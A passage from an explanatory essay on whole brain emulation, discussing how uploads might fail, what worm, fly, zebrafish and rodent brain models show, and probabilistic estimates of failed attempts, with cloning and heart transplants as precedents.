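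In a comment under his 2012 post, Myers argued that uploaders had overlooked all this. He wrote that an accelerated emulation would be a brain "running very fast in a sensory deprivation tank", and that nobody could understand a brain apart from physiology, hormones and sensation. Another commenter, Andrew G., agreed that uploaders underestimated the task, but replied that a simulated body and surroundings would have fewer connections than the brain and so be easier to build. He thought that simulating them with classical physics would be good enough to keep the person sane.

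Proponents had considered the body. The 2008 roadmap has a chapter on simulating it and another on its surroundings, and also discusses hormones and nutrients. It estimates that simulating a convincing environment for all the senses would take a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to simulate the brain.

The plan to simulate a body answers Myers if his objection is that the body makes uploading impossible, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about faults, because the simulated body may be a bad one. The roadmap reports that nobody had yet worked on smell or taste in virtual reality, and it predicts that fairly simple models of hormones and nutrients will be enough. Another commenter on Myers's post, Marcus Ranum, asked what would happen if the upload felt excruciating phantom pain throughout its missing body, or panicked because it could not detect a heartbeat, both of which could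 happen even with a perfect brain model.

Myers also demanded far more detail than most proponents think necessary, including the position of scarce molecules in each of the dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit. Whether a model needs such detail depends on scale separation, and neither side can settle that by argument. If Myers is right, early emulations at the level of cells and currents would probably not work at all, rather than work with faults.

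### Scattered errors and shared errors

If a method gets 0.1% of the synapses wrong in a brain that has 10<sup>14</sup> of them, the model has a hundred billion wrong synapses. Spread evenly over 86 billion neurons, that is little more than one wrong synapse per neuron, out of more than a thousand. One bad input in a thousand will rarely change whether a cell fires.

Scattered errors can be harmless even when there are many more of them, because they tend to cancel. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 equal inputs, and the model makes each one 10% too strong or 10% too weak at random. The error in the total is typically 10% divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.3%. If every input is 10% too strong, the errors don't cancel and the total is also 10% too high.

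A shared error does even more damage when it affects only one type of cell. Much of the brain's activity depends on a balance between signals that excite neurons and signals that inhibit them. Suppose a neuron receives 100 units of excitation and 90 of inhibition, for a net excitation of 10. If the model makes inhibitory synapses 10% too weak, inhibition falls to 81 and net excitation almost doubles to 19, although no single synapse is badly wrong. The same thing would happen throughout the brain, leaving few healthy regions to compensate. A severe imbalance could cause a seizure, and a milder one might leave the upload anxious or unable to sleep.

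A drug that acts on one type of receptor may change a person's mood or perception for hours while leaving every connection between neurons in place.

Several of the likely errors would be repeated throughout the emulation. Software that cannot recognise silent synapses will treat them all as active, a neuromodulator left out of the model will be absent from the whole brain, and a mistake in a learning rule will affect every synapse that follows it. None of these errors would show up in the proportion of synapses that a scan records correctly, which is the obvious measure of its quality.

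Scattered errors can also do harm. If the same hundred billion wrong synapses were concentrated in fewer cells, about 86 million neurons could have all their connections wrong. A commenter on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* argued that losing 1% of the brain's neurons would be enough to destroy the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and leave someone apparently brain-dead, whereas a person might not notice a larger loss spread thinly. The remark was informal, but its basic point is sound. Linssen and Koene likewise say that the effect of rare wiring errors depends on where they fall and on how robustly the brain stores information. A memory held in relatively few synapses could vanish while the rest of the mind was fine.

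### Why damaged brains keep working

People live with much worse damage than one wrong synapse per neuron. Healthy adults lose neurons as they age, and many stroke patients recover much of what they lost. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a hemisphere of the brain to stop severe epilepsy, mostly in children, and many of these patients go on to walk, talk and attend school. Compared with these losses, a few errors in a scan may seem unimportant.

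This is a good reason to doubt that small scattered errors would ruin an upload, but a weaker reason to expect an upload without faults, since many stroke survivors have lasting trouble with speech or movement. The patient known as H.M. could still hold a conversation after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953, but he formed almost no new lasting memories in the remaining 55 years of his life. Cases like these support the premise that a mind can be badly damaged and keep running. Davidad has reportedly said that an upload might resemble H.M. because its makers had not worked out how to simulate changes in synapses.

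Injured brains also have advantages that an upload might lack. The tissue that survives a stroke is still normal, tuned by a lifetime of use, and can gradually take over lost functions. Children who have a hemisphere removed are young enough for the other one to reorganise, and in many of them disease had already begun to shift functions to it before the operation. An upload could have slightly wrong values in every region from the start, with no intact region to relearn from.

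An upload would also depend on simulated repair mechanisms. Recovery from brain damage relies on synapses changing, and Davidad expects that uploads made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Such an upload could not recover from its other faults. One with good learning rules might recover from scattered errors, as a patient recovers from a small stroke. But although brains evolved to tolerate noise and dying cells, they never had to evolve a tolerance for modeling errors such as a wrongly estimated constant.

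### Copying without understanding

Byrnes thinks that engineers who copied a brain without understanding it would end up with faults that nobody could diagnose. Their upload would be an enormous list of neurons, each with its own properties and connections. Until its behaviour happened to match the original brain's, Byrnes says, they would have "a bad model and no clue how to fix it". Engineers who understood the brain could instead write a program that people can read, with learning algorithms and labels such as "prediction error", and load into it the memories and desires found in a particular scan. If something were missing from that program, they might be able to work out what it was and go back to measure it.

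One of his examples is breastfeeding, during which neurons in the hypothalamus release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses every few minutes. Researchers knew exactly what they wanted to explain, and the cells were unusually easy to study, but building a model that produced the pulses still took decades. In a successful model from 2008, the cells released oxytocin and other signals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive input. A modeller who assumed that dendrites only receive signals would not have reproduced the pulses, and might not have known they were missing.

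Byrnes also quotes a book on a circuit of about thirty neurons in the lobster's stomach. Scientists have known its wiring for decades but still cannot fully explain how it produces its limited range of behaviour. An upload's makers would face this problem in thousands of circuits, often without knowing what a circuit was supposed to do. The individual parts may be complicated too. Some synapses in the thalamus join three neurons instead of two, and Byrnes suspects that the brain has many such oddities.

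Byrnes attributes the opposing view to Davidad and the economist Robin Hanson, but warns that he may have misunderstood them. Hanson argues in his book *The Age of Em* that the brain's main function is to process signals, so evolution should have kept the parts that carry signals largely separate from everything else in the cell. A modeller could then ignore most of the cell's machinery. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson wrote that it is enough to identify the important signals in each part of a system and work out how that part turns inputs into outputs. As evidence, he cited 200,000 people who hear through artificial ears.

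Davidad argues that a model of membranes and synapses should capture fast thought. On this argument, people react quickly, so single neurons must respond even more quickly, and in that time chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. The rest of the processing must therefore be electrical, and it must happen at membranes, because cells can maintain a voltage difference only there.

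Both arguments are stronger evidence that emulation could work than that early emulations would be free of faults. An artificial ear feeds a living brain, which can spend months learning to interpret a crude signal. In an upload, the parts around a slightly faulty part would also be artificial, so there would be no living brain to adapt to it. As several commenters objected, Davidad's argument covers only quick reactions, whereas learning and sustained thought can take hours. He accepts that his uploads would probably not learn, and has no strong view on whether they could still help to reduce existential risks, such as the danger from advanced AI.

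The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation will require some understanding of function, both to decide which data matter and to test the result. Sandberg, who took part in the 2023 discussion, worried that a project might keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted the data. Models with different parameter values can produce the same firing in one test and behave differently in another, so an upload could match every recording its makers had and still go wrong in a new situation.

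Sandberg thought that AI assistants could help check the simulator, scan and biological data for mistakes, but that it would still be hard to work out what was missing altogether. AI research agents have improved greatly since then and may make Byrnes's readable version much easier to achieve. But they would still need the right measurements. If the original brain no longer existed, they could get these only from stored tissue or other people's brains.

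### Running the model before the faults are known

Even careful developers could run a faulty emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that much of the evidence about how much detail a model needs will come from trial and error. Researchers would emulate small systems at several levels of detail and compare the results with the real systems. If a model left out something important, they might first notice when they ran it and it behaved strangely.

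Most of these trials could use animals. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan starts with invertebrates, then moves to mice or rats, and then to larger mammals, partly to investigate safety, before it reaches people. Patient developers could find many of the errors that animal and human emulations share, since a bad learning rule or a missing modulator would probably harm a monkey emulation too. So the premise that developers will run human emulations too early is the easiest of the four to avoid, at least in part.

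Animal trials could not reveal every fault. A monkey cannot report that its childhood memories seem unfamiliar. Every scan would also have its own gaps and tracing mistakes, so success with one brain would not show that the next scan was sound. Some errors would take months or years to have visible effects, so developers would have to wait that long to rule them out.

A developer or a government could decide to delay human emulation while such doubts remain, but some volunteers would not want to wait. In the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, one person said that they would probably volunteer if they knew that cancer would kill them within a few weeks.

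## What computer models of animal brains show so far

The only direct evidence about how emulations go wrong comes from models of animal brains, mainly those of a roundworm, the fruit fly, the zebrafish larva and rodents. None of these models is a finished emulation, but some are detailed enough to compare with the real animal neuron by neuron.

### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easiest case, since its nervous system is tiny and biologists have mapped the wiring of about ten individual worms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models that connect the worm's nervous system to a simulated body now reproduce some basic behaviours. None of these models is convincing yet, and an experiment on living worms helps to explain why.

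For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons they could switch on with light, one at a time. A fluorescent protein showed which other neurons responded over the next 30 seconds. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They then repeated the experiment in a computer model. In the model, the number of synapses set the strength of each connection, and gene activity determined whether it was excitatory or inhibitory.

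The model was roughly right about which pairs of neurons would respond strongly, but guessing the average for every pair would have predicted the size of the responses more accurately. Many neurons that share a synapse showed no sign of passing a signal, and some pairs responded strongly when they should barely have responded.

The team next fitted the strengths and signs of the known connections to the measurements, without adding any connections. Agreement improved but was still poor, so wrong values for the known connections could not be the whole problem. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch, and a wiring diagram does not include these signals. In mutant worms that lack one of the main ways of releasing such chemicals, the measurements matched the wiring somewhat better. The chemicals can even reverse a connection's apparent effect. For example, one temperature-sensing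 neuron has the machinery to inhibit its partner but excites it instead, because it also releases a peptide.

The experiment was also limited because the worms were immobilised and less active than normal, and the same pair of neurons often responded differently from one trial to the next. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, a later and less ambitious study, covers only a core group of neurons that control forward and backward movement. Left alone, the simulated group settles into a state that favours moving forward, a bias that earlier research had also found in the worm.

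### The fly's feeding and grooming circuits

Models of the fruit fly have done better, at least on simple reflexes. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models about 127,000 neurons, using the connectome and a prediction of each neuron's neurotransmitter. In every model neuron, input pushes the voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, and the neuron fires if the voltage crosses a threshold. Every synapse gives a push of the same size. The team adjusted only this size, and chose it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons would fire the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube.

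The team then activated or silenced neurons in the model and did the same in living flies. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. Some were new to biology, such as the prediction that a little-understood class of taste neurons would discourage feeding, which experiments confirmed. The exact wiring mattered, because when the team shuffled the strengths of the connections, sugar made the motor neuron fire in only 1 simulation out of 100.

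The 91% figure somewhat overstates how well the model predicts. It includes a screen of 106 cell types, in which the model predicted whether activating each one would make the fly extend its proboscis. The model was right about 101, but only 14 types had any effect, so predicting "no" every time would have been right about 92. Without the screen, accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable value.

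The fly model's mistakes had recognisable causes. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it. One cell type in the real fly seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting a second inhibitory cell that normally suppresses the rest of the circuit. Inhibiting a silent cell does nothing, so the model missed the effect. It also failed on a cell type that probably signals through peptides, which the model leaves out. It also omits electrical synapses, hunger and the shapes of neurons, and its synapses never change, so it cannot learn.

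### Why identical wiring can produce different behaviour

Suppose a neuron receives ten synapses from a cell that excites it and ten from a cell that inhibits it, and both cells become active when a light comes on. If each excitatory synapse has a strength of 2 and each inhibitory synapse a strength of 1, the total input is +10 and the neuron responds to the light. If the strengths are reversed, the total is −10 and the light silences the neuron. A connectome would look the same in both cases. Recording the neuron's activity once while the light came on would show which case was true.

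Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, studied this problem on a much larger scale. Their model of the fly's motion-detecting circuits has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Electron microscopy supplied the wiring but left 734 values unknown, which set how quickly each type of neuron reacts, its resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. To find them, the team trained the network to detect movement in video clips, without using any recordings from a fly's brain.

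They made 50 networks this way, all with the same wiring but different values. All learned the task about equally well. Their combined prediction of whether a cell prefers brightening or darkening was right for all 32 cell types that biologists had tested. But the networks differed on a cell type called T4c, which in real flies responds to upward movement. In some networks it preferred upward movement, in others it preferred downward movement, and in a third group it had no preference. Compared with the upward group, the average error on the task was only 0.4% higher in the downward group and 1.1% higher in the group without a preference.

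A test of performance alone would therefore hardly have distinguished a network that worked like a fly's brain from one with a key cell type reversed. The reversed network could perform about as well partly because each network was trained together with a second, artificial network that read its output. This second network could probably learn to interpret a reversed signal.

Measuring one cell type would have removed much of the ambiguity. If researchers keep only the networks in which T4c prefers upward movement, two of the cell types that feed into it also behave correctly. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* cites theoretical work that similarly found that one wiring diagram often allows many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can show which pattern is real.

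Lappalainen and colleagues also found that networks with sparse wiring are easier to reconstruct. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each one from its wiring and its task. The correlation between the copy's activity and the original's was 0.85 when neurons had 10% of the possible connections and 0.38 when they had 80%, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

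Sparse wiring helps human emulation, since a human neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. The rest of the method is harder to apply to humans because it needs a known task to train on, and nobody can specify the task of most circuits in a human brain. The fly model also assumes that all cells of one type share the same values, so researchers can learn about hundreds of cells by recording from one. This assumption could work for the general properties of human cells, but it would not work for the particular synaptic strengths that store one person's memories.

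### Flies with simulated bodies

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. According to The Transmitter's *digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, the company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Eon's more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a combination of existing models and warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's full behaviour. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 model, worked on the virtual fly. He also co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation by Zanichelli and colleagues, which discloses that he owns shares in Eon.

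Two weeks after Eon's announcement, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington posted a response. They connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the link between them to imitate real flies, and the body walked like a fly. If the link is trained enough, realistic movement is almost no evidence that the brain model is right.

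Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by not training any part of their fly model (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, 2026). The table compares their model with Eon's.

| Part of the model | Eon Systems, March 2026 | Minnick and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Brain, about 140,000 neurons | Brain and nerve cord, 172,433 neurons |
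| Values for neurons and synapses | From Shiu and colleagues, plus the trained vision model, which hardly affects behaviour so far | From Shiu and colleagues, with no further fitting |
| Walking | Controllers with training in imitating real flies | The virtual body's own gait, with leg movements scaled by the motor neurons |
| Steering | A few output neurons, with hand-chosen effects on the body | Mainly a hand-written rule that compares the smell on the left and right |
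| Learning | Largely missing | One class of synapse weakens when the researchers supply a punishment signal |

Minnick and colleagues tested 20 simulated flies in nine arenas with walls and a total of 32 odour sources. The flies reached 95% of the sources. When the team rewired the network so that each neuron kept the same number of connections but had different partners, the flies reached 18%. When the team switched off the flies' senses and replayed the original flies' leg commands from a slightly different starting direction, the flies reached 2%.

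These numbers are strong evidence that the real wiring mattered, but it contributed less than a reader might infer from them. The hand-written rule worked out which way to turn, and the network mainly supplied a signal for whether the smell was worth approaching. In one arena, the team deleted the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that produces this signal, and the flies found no sources of the smell. When the researchers set the signal to a normal value by hand, the same flies found every source, still without a mushroom body.

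The team also tested 15 pathways whose roles in real flies were already known. Seven worked without changes, and several others worked only after the researchers added a missing element. For example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the jump's motor neuron, because in a real fly the two also share an electrical synapse that the connectome does not include. The researchers fixed this by adding a substitute by hand. Some steering neurons work by reducing activity on one side of the body, which the model could not reproduce because its network starts out silent.

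The most instructive fault was in the sense of smell. In a real fly, 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body, respond to a given odour. In the model, 68% responded, and largely the same cells responded to different odours. Most of the cells that responded kept firing after the odour was gone. The main cause was one class of synapse that was much too strong in the model.

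The same network had found 95% of the odour sources, and the fault affected its behaviour only when the researchers tested learning. After they gave 20 flies a punishment signal in the presence of a smell, none approached the smell. But flies that received the signal without any smell also learned to avoid that smell. When the researchers reduced the faulty class of synapse to 15% of its strength, only flies that received the smell and the punishment together learned to avoid the smell.

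An upload could have the same kind of defect. An error shared by all its synapses of one type might distort what it learns without changing its everyday behaviour, and its makers would find the error only if they happened to run the right test.

The virtual flies also tolerated scattered damage fairly well. In an arena with three sources, flies missing a random 20% of their neurons still found 2.5 on average, while those missing half found 0.3. Removing just the 1% of neurons with the most synapses left them unable to find any, mostly because their legs almost stopped moving.

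### The zebrafish larva

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can record activity in most of a living larva's brain. These recordings mainly use calcium signals and typically capture 1 to 30 images per second, too few to detect individual spikes.

Larval zebrafish are well suited to testing forecasts of brain activity. In 2025, Google Research and its partners released ZAPBench, a benchmark based on a two-hour recording of about 70,000 neurons in one larva. Models are given a short stretch of activity and must predict the next 30 seconds. A team is also mapping the same fish's wiring, so future models should be able to use both the wiring and the recorded activity.

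Good forecasts alone would not show that a model is an emulation rather than a simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that also cover how the model behaves in a body and how it responds to controlled interference, such as switching off a group of neurons.

Models that try to copy the causes of the activity cover much less of the brain. One simulation based on a partial wiring diagram predicted activity in the circuit that holds a zebrafish's eyes steady. Others, with simulated bodies, reproduce how a larva swims along with moving scenery. The zebrafish may still be the first animal with a brain for which researchers can check a model against the individual they scanned.

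### Rodents and the Human Brain Project

The best-known attempts to simulate a mammal's brain began long before anyone had the necessary data. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005, hoping to simulate a rodent's brain and eventually a human one. In 2015 the project published a model of about 31,000 neurons, representing about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. The model neurons had realistic branches and ion channels, which made them far more detailed than those in the fly models.

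The team studied sample cells from many rats and filled the simulated volume with copies of them. Because nobody had mapped the wiring of that piece of cortex, they used an algorithm to place synapses where the cells' branches came close together. The model reproduced several patterns of activity that researchers had seen in real tissue. The simulated piece was too small to produce any behaviour, and because the data came from many animals, it was not a copy of any particular rat's brain.

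Markram suggested in 2009 that a simulated human brain might be possible within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost around €600 million, grew out of that ambition. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management. The project then shifted towards brain atlases, software and shared computing facilities, many of which researchers still use. It never produced a working emulation of a mouse or human brain.

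Better data now exist for a small part of the mouse brain. One dataset combines the wiring of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with recordings from nearly 12,000 of the same animal's neurons. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that artificial networks do better on decision-making tasks when their starting values are based on this wiring. The result is useful for AI and neuroscience, but these networks do not emulate the mouse.

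### What carries over to human uploads

These models have mostly failed by being incomplete: a circuit stays inactive, a reflex is missing, or the simulated animal cannot learn. The worm and fly results make it likely that a human model built from wiring alone would have similar gaps, since human brains also use peptides, electrical synapses and constant background activity. An incomplete fly model is still useful for research, but a human emulation with the same gaps might be a person who could not form memories or feel hungry.

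The fly results also give some support to optimists. A model with identical neurons and one adjustable value predicted most of what happened in two real circuits, which would be surprising if every molecule mattered. But these circuits were short, fast pathways from the senses to the muscles, which probably depend least on the brain's slower chemistry.

Researchers could explain many of the fly models' failures because they already knew how the real circuits worked. For example, biologists had described the electrical synapse in the escape circuit decades before the model failed without it. Researchers lack this knowledge for most human circuits, and the experiments that would provide it, such as switching off chosen neurons, are rarely possible in people.

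There is even less evidence about copying an individual. Shiu and colleagues built their model from one fly's brain and tested it against other flies, and Randi and colleagues pooled their measurements from 113 worms. Such tests can show that a model behaves like a typical member of its species, but nobody has shown that a model retains what the original animal had learned.

No one has tested whether these models would keep working properly over time. The learning experiment by Minnick and colleagues lasted only eight six-second episodes per fly. Most of the other models have fixed synapses, so even if one ran steadily for a year, that would not be evidence that an upload with changing synapses would be stable.

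None of the studies measured wellbeing, and it is unclear what a researcher would measure in a simulated fly. The closest they came was a punishment signal that the researchers imposed from outside to weaken certain synapses.

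## How many attempts might fail before one works

The animal models show how emulations go wrong, but they give no failure rate for human ones. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many human uploads would fail before one worked. The closest is Hanson (1994), who discussed "proto-uploads" in *If Uploads Come First*. These are brain models that are not quite good enough, for example because they get the hormonal control of emotions wrong. He expected most of them to go crazy or attempt suicide, but did not estimate how many there would be.

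Any estimate of the number of failures therefore rests on assumptions about things nobody has measured. Arithmetic can still show which assumptions make that number small and which make it enormous.

### Four counts

A project could count its failures by the people whose brains it scanned without getting a working emulation, the faulty models it built, or the runs that went wrong. It could also add up the subjective time that the failed minds lived through, meaning time as an emulation would experience it. An emulation running at five times natural speed lives through five subjective hours in one hour of real time.

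These counts can differ enormously. In each of the imaginary projects below, 19 models fail and the twentieth works.

| Imaginary project | People scanned in vain | Failed models | Failed runs | Subjective time in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new volunteer for every model, with faults that show within a day | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 days |
| One volunteer, with 50 one-hour runs of each faulty model | 0 | 19 | 950 | about 40 days |
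| One volunteer, with faults that take a year to show | 0 | 19 | 19 | 19 years |

Someone who cares mainly about volunteers' lives would prefer either project with one volunteer, but someone worried about distress in the failed minds might think the year-long runs are by far the worst.

The speed of the computer matters too. The 2024 simulation at Fudan University ran at 1/120 of natural speed. At that rate, a month-long run would contain only six hours of subjective time.

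*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary case in which the counts are even further apart. A company builds an emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her processing is incoherent at first, so the engineers adjust her parameters by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and it takes about another million years to become coherent. The project involves thousands of scans and millions of years of subjective time, but arguably only one model. Bradley and Saad invented these numbers for a moral argument, not as a forecast.

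Each count also depends on how we define a working upload. More uploads will wake up and talk than will keep the original's memories, and fewer still will stay well for ten years. Hanson suggested that even good uploads might go crazy after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience.

### If every attempt has the same chance

Suppose each attempt works with probability p, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The first success then takes 1/p attempts on average. All but the last of these are failures, so the expected number of failures is 1/p − 1. That gives 1 failure if p is 50%, 19 if p is 5%, and 99 if p is 1%.

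The actual number of attempts needed could be far from the average. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, one project in twenty would succeed the first time, but 36% would have no success after 20 attempts, and about 5% would have none after 58.

An upload requires several stages to succeed, so its overall chance of success may be much lower than the chance at any one stage. Suppose there are six stages: preserving the brain, scanning it, tracing the wiring, estimating the functional parameters, getting the learning rules right, and connecting the model to a body. If each stage independently works 80% of the time, all six work 26% of the time, and a project should expect about 3 failures before its first success. If each works half the time, the overall chance is 1 in 64, and the expected number of failures is 63.

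One weak stage can account for most of the failures. If five stages work 95% of the time and one works only 10% of the time, the expected number of failures is about 12. Making the five good stages perfect would lower that only to 9, while raising the weak stage to 50% would lower it to fewer than 2. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the most uncertain part is the set of rules by which neurons change over hours and days. If that is right, better microscopes alone would not be enough to keep the number of failures small.

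The stages also affect what sort of failures a project has. If each stage works half the time, and engineers notice every failure at once and stop that attempt, 32 of the 63 expected failures would happen during preservation, 16 during scanning and 8 during tracing. Only the remaining 7 would involve wrong parameters, wrong learning rules or a bad body. If the engineers noticed nothing until they started the model, they might run many more of the 63.

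### If developers learn from failures

A fixed chance of success is too pessimistic if engineers find out what went wrong each time. Suppose the chance starts at 1% and doubles after every failure, to 2%, 4%, 8% and so on. The eighth attempt is then certain to work, so there can be at most 7 failures. To find the average, one adds up the chance that the first attempt fails, the chance that the first two both fail, and so on:

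0.99 + 0.97 + 0.93 + 0.86 + 0.72 + 0.49 + 0.18 ≈ 5

If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and researchers learned nothing from failures, the expected number of failures before the first success would be 99. If the chance rose by just one percentage point after each failure, the expected number would be about 11.

This kind of progress requires engineers to identify the fault, which might be very hard if they had copied the brain without understanding it. They would also have to wait for the fault to appear. If it took 18 months to show, a team that started a new attempt every three months would start five more with the same fault before it saw anything wrong with the first. Attempts started all at once would also be unable to benefit from each other's failures.

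### If nobody knows the chance

Nobody knows what p is. One simple way to represent complete ignorance is to treat every value between 0 and 100% as equally likely. The chance that the first n attempts all fail is then 1/(n + 1).

If p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is drawn at random between 0 and 1, each attempt can be modeled as drawing another number in the same way and succeeding if that number is below p. The first n attempts all fail exactly when p is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance that all n attempts fail is 1/(n + 1).

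| Attempts made | Chance that all have failed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

The first attempt has an even chance of working, but the average number of failures is infinite. It equals 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, a sum that grows slowly but without limit. The average is infinite because p might be tiny, which is unlikely but would mean a huge number of failures.

No real project would go on forever. If developers gave up after 100 attempts, they would average only about 4 failures, with a 1% chance of never succeeding. So under this assumption, the expected number of failures depends heavily on how long developers are willing to keep trying.

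Past failures now help predict the next attempt, which they did not when p was fixed and known. After nine failures in a row, the next attempt has a 1 in 11 chance of working, and there is an even chance that the next ten will all fail. Developers who said after each failure that the next attempt would probably work would usually be wrong.

Treating all values as equally likely is also generous, because it gives the first attempt a 50% chance of working. A more sceptical person might spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that p is equally likely to lie between 0.1% and 1%, between 1% and 10%, or between 10% and 100%. The median number of failures before a success is then 17, and the average is about 144. No evidence shows which starting assumption is better, and the choice changes the answer more than any detail of the calculation.

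### Why one shared fault can cause a long run of failures

Long runs of failures are much more likely if the attempts could share a fault. For example, the first attempt could have a 25% chance of working in either of two situations. In one, every attempt has an independent 25% chance. In the other, there is a 50% chance that the method has a hidden fault that ruins every attempt, and without that fault, each attempt has a 50% chance of working.

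| Attempts made | Chance that all fail, independent attempts | Chance that all fail, possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 24% | 52% |
| 10 | 6% | 50% |

Repeating the same procedure can eventually succeed if attempts fail independently, but not if they all share a fault, and after five failures such a fault is about 97% likely. The number of failures then depends on how quickly someone finds the fault. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of revealing it, the team should expect 20 failures before it knows what to fix.

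Emulations are especially prone to shared faults, because developers would use the same scanning method, software and learning rules for everybody. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that people differ mostly in their wiring, and that the field may therefore need to work out the learning rules more or less only once. A mistake in those rules would then affect every upload, but a single correction could fix them all.

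Developers might also fail to notice that different uploads share a fault. A missing neuromodulator could make one upload apathetic and another anxious, depending on the original person. If the developers treated these as unrelated problems and adjusted each model separately, the next upload would have the same fault.

### Cloning

Mammal cloning is one precedent for a technology with a very low success rate. Technicians replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell, then transfer the resulting embryo to a surrogate mother. According to Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing*, producing Dolly the sheep took 277 of these nuclear transfers. Only 29 of the eggs developed into embryos suitable for transfer to ewes, and Dolly was the one lamb born.

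Monkeys proved harder to clone, and researchers in Shanghai announced the first two macaques cloned from body cells only in 2018. A 2024 paper, *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, reports live-birth rates of 2.5% and 1.5% for cloned macaques of this species, 1% to 3% for most mammals, and 5% to 20% for cattle. It also reports frequent abnormalities in the tissues that support the embryo, such as the placenta, and many clones seem to share this fault.

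Cloning also gives reason to doubt that success rates will double with every attempt. Dolly was the only lamb born from 29 transferred embryos, a rate of 3.4%, although a rate based on one success is very uncertain. Almost thirty years later, *Factors Influencing the Production Efficiency of Cloned Pigs* (2026) found rates between 1.5% and 2.9%, depending on how many embryos each surrogate received. Because sheep and pigs differ, this does not prove that the technique hasn't improved, but cloning is clearly still unreliable after decades of practice.

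Most of these failures happened long before there was an animal that could feel anything. *Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer* gives detailed figures for pigs, covering 18,649 transferred embryos.

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Embryos transferred | 18,649 |
| Piglets born, alive or dead | 318 |
| Piglets born alive | 243 |
| Healthy piglets | 97 |

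There were about 191 failures for every healthy piglet, and 99% of those failures happened before a live birth. Of the piglets born alive, 60% were not healthy. Some had malformations such as an oversized tongue, and 100 piglets died soon after birth. These animals add little to the total number of failures, but they are the ones most likely to have suffered.

Cloning can also fail late in pregnancy or soon after birth. *CD46 Gene Editing Confers Ex Vivo BVDV Resistance in Fibroblasts* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers transferred 33 cloned embryos to 33 cows. Six fetuses were still alive after 200 days, but four of these pregnancies ended without a live calf. The other two produced live calves, which died within hours.

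### Heart transplants

Early heart transplants had fewer failures, but each one happened to a human patient. Christiaan Barnard performed the first human-to-human transplant in Cape Town in December 1967, and his patient, Louis Washkansky, lived for 18 days. Surgeons around the world performed about a hundred more in 1968. Most of the patients died within months, and many hospitals stopped doing the operation.

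Surgeons had practised on dogs and knew how to sew in a heart. The main problem was that the patient's immune system attacked the new organ, and the drugs that suppressed this attack left the patient open to infection. This was a shared fault in the sense above, because it threatened patients in every hospital, however skilled the surgeon. Results improved as doctors learned to detect rejection earlier, and again in the 1980s when they began using the drug ciclosporin.

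The patients were adults who could understand what was happening to them. They were also dying of heart disease, so most had little time left to lose if the operation failed. A terminally ill volunteer uploaded by destructive scanning would also have little time to lose, while a healthy person would risk much more.

### Which precedent is closer

Before anyone runs the model, a failed upload resembles a failed cloning attempt. Badly preserved tissue or an unreadable scan would end the attempt before there was a mind that could suffer, although the volunteer would still have lost their brain. Once the model is running, heart transplants are the better comparison. Most faulty clones die before they develop much of a nervous system, but a model of an adult brain has all its neurons from the start, and perhaps a lifetime of memories. If emulations can feel, which is a separate question, there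 might be no long early period in which failure is harmless.

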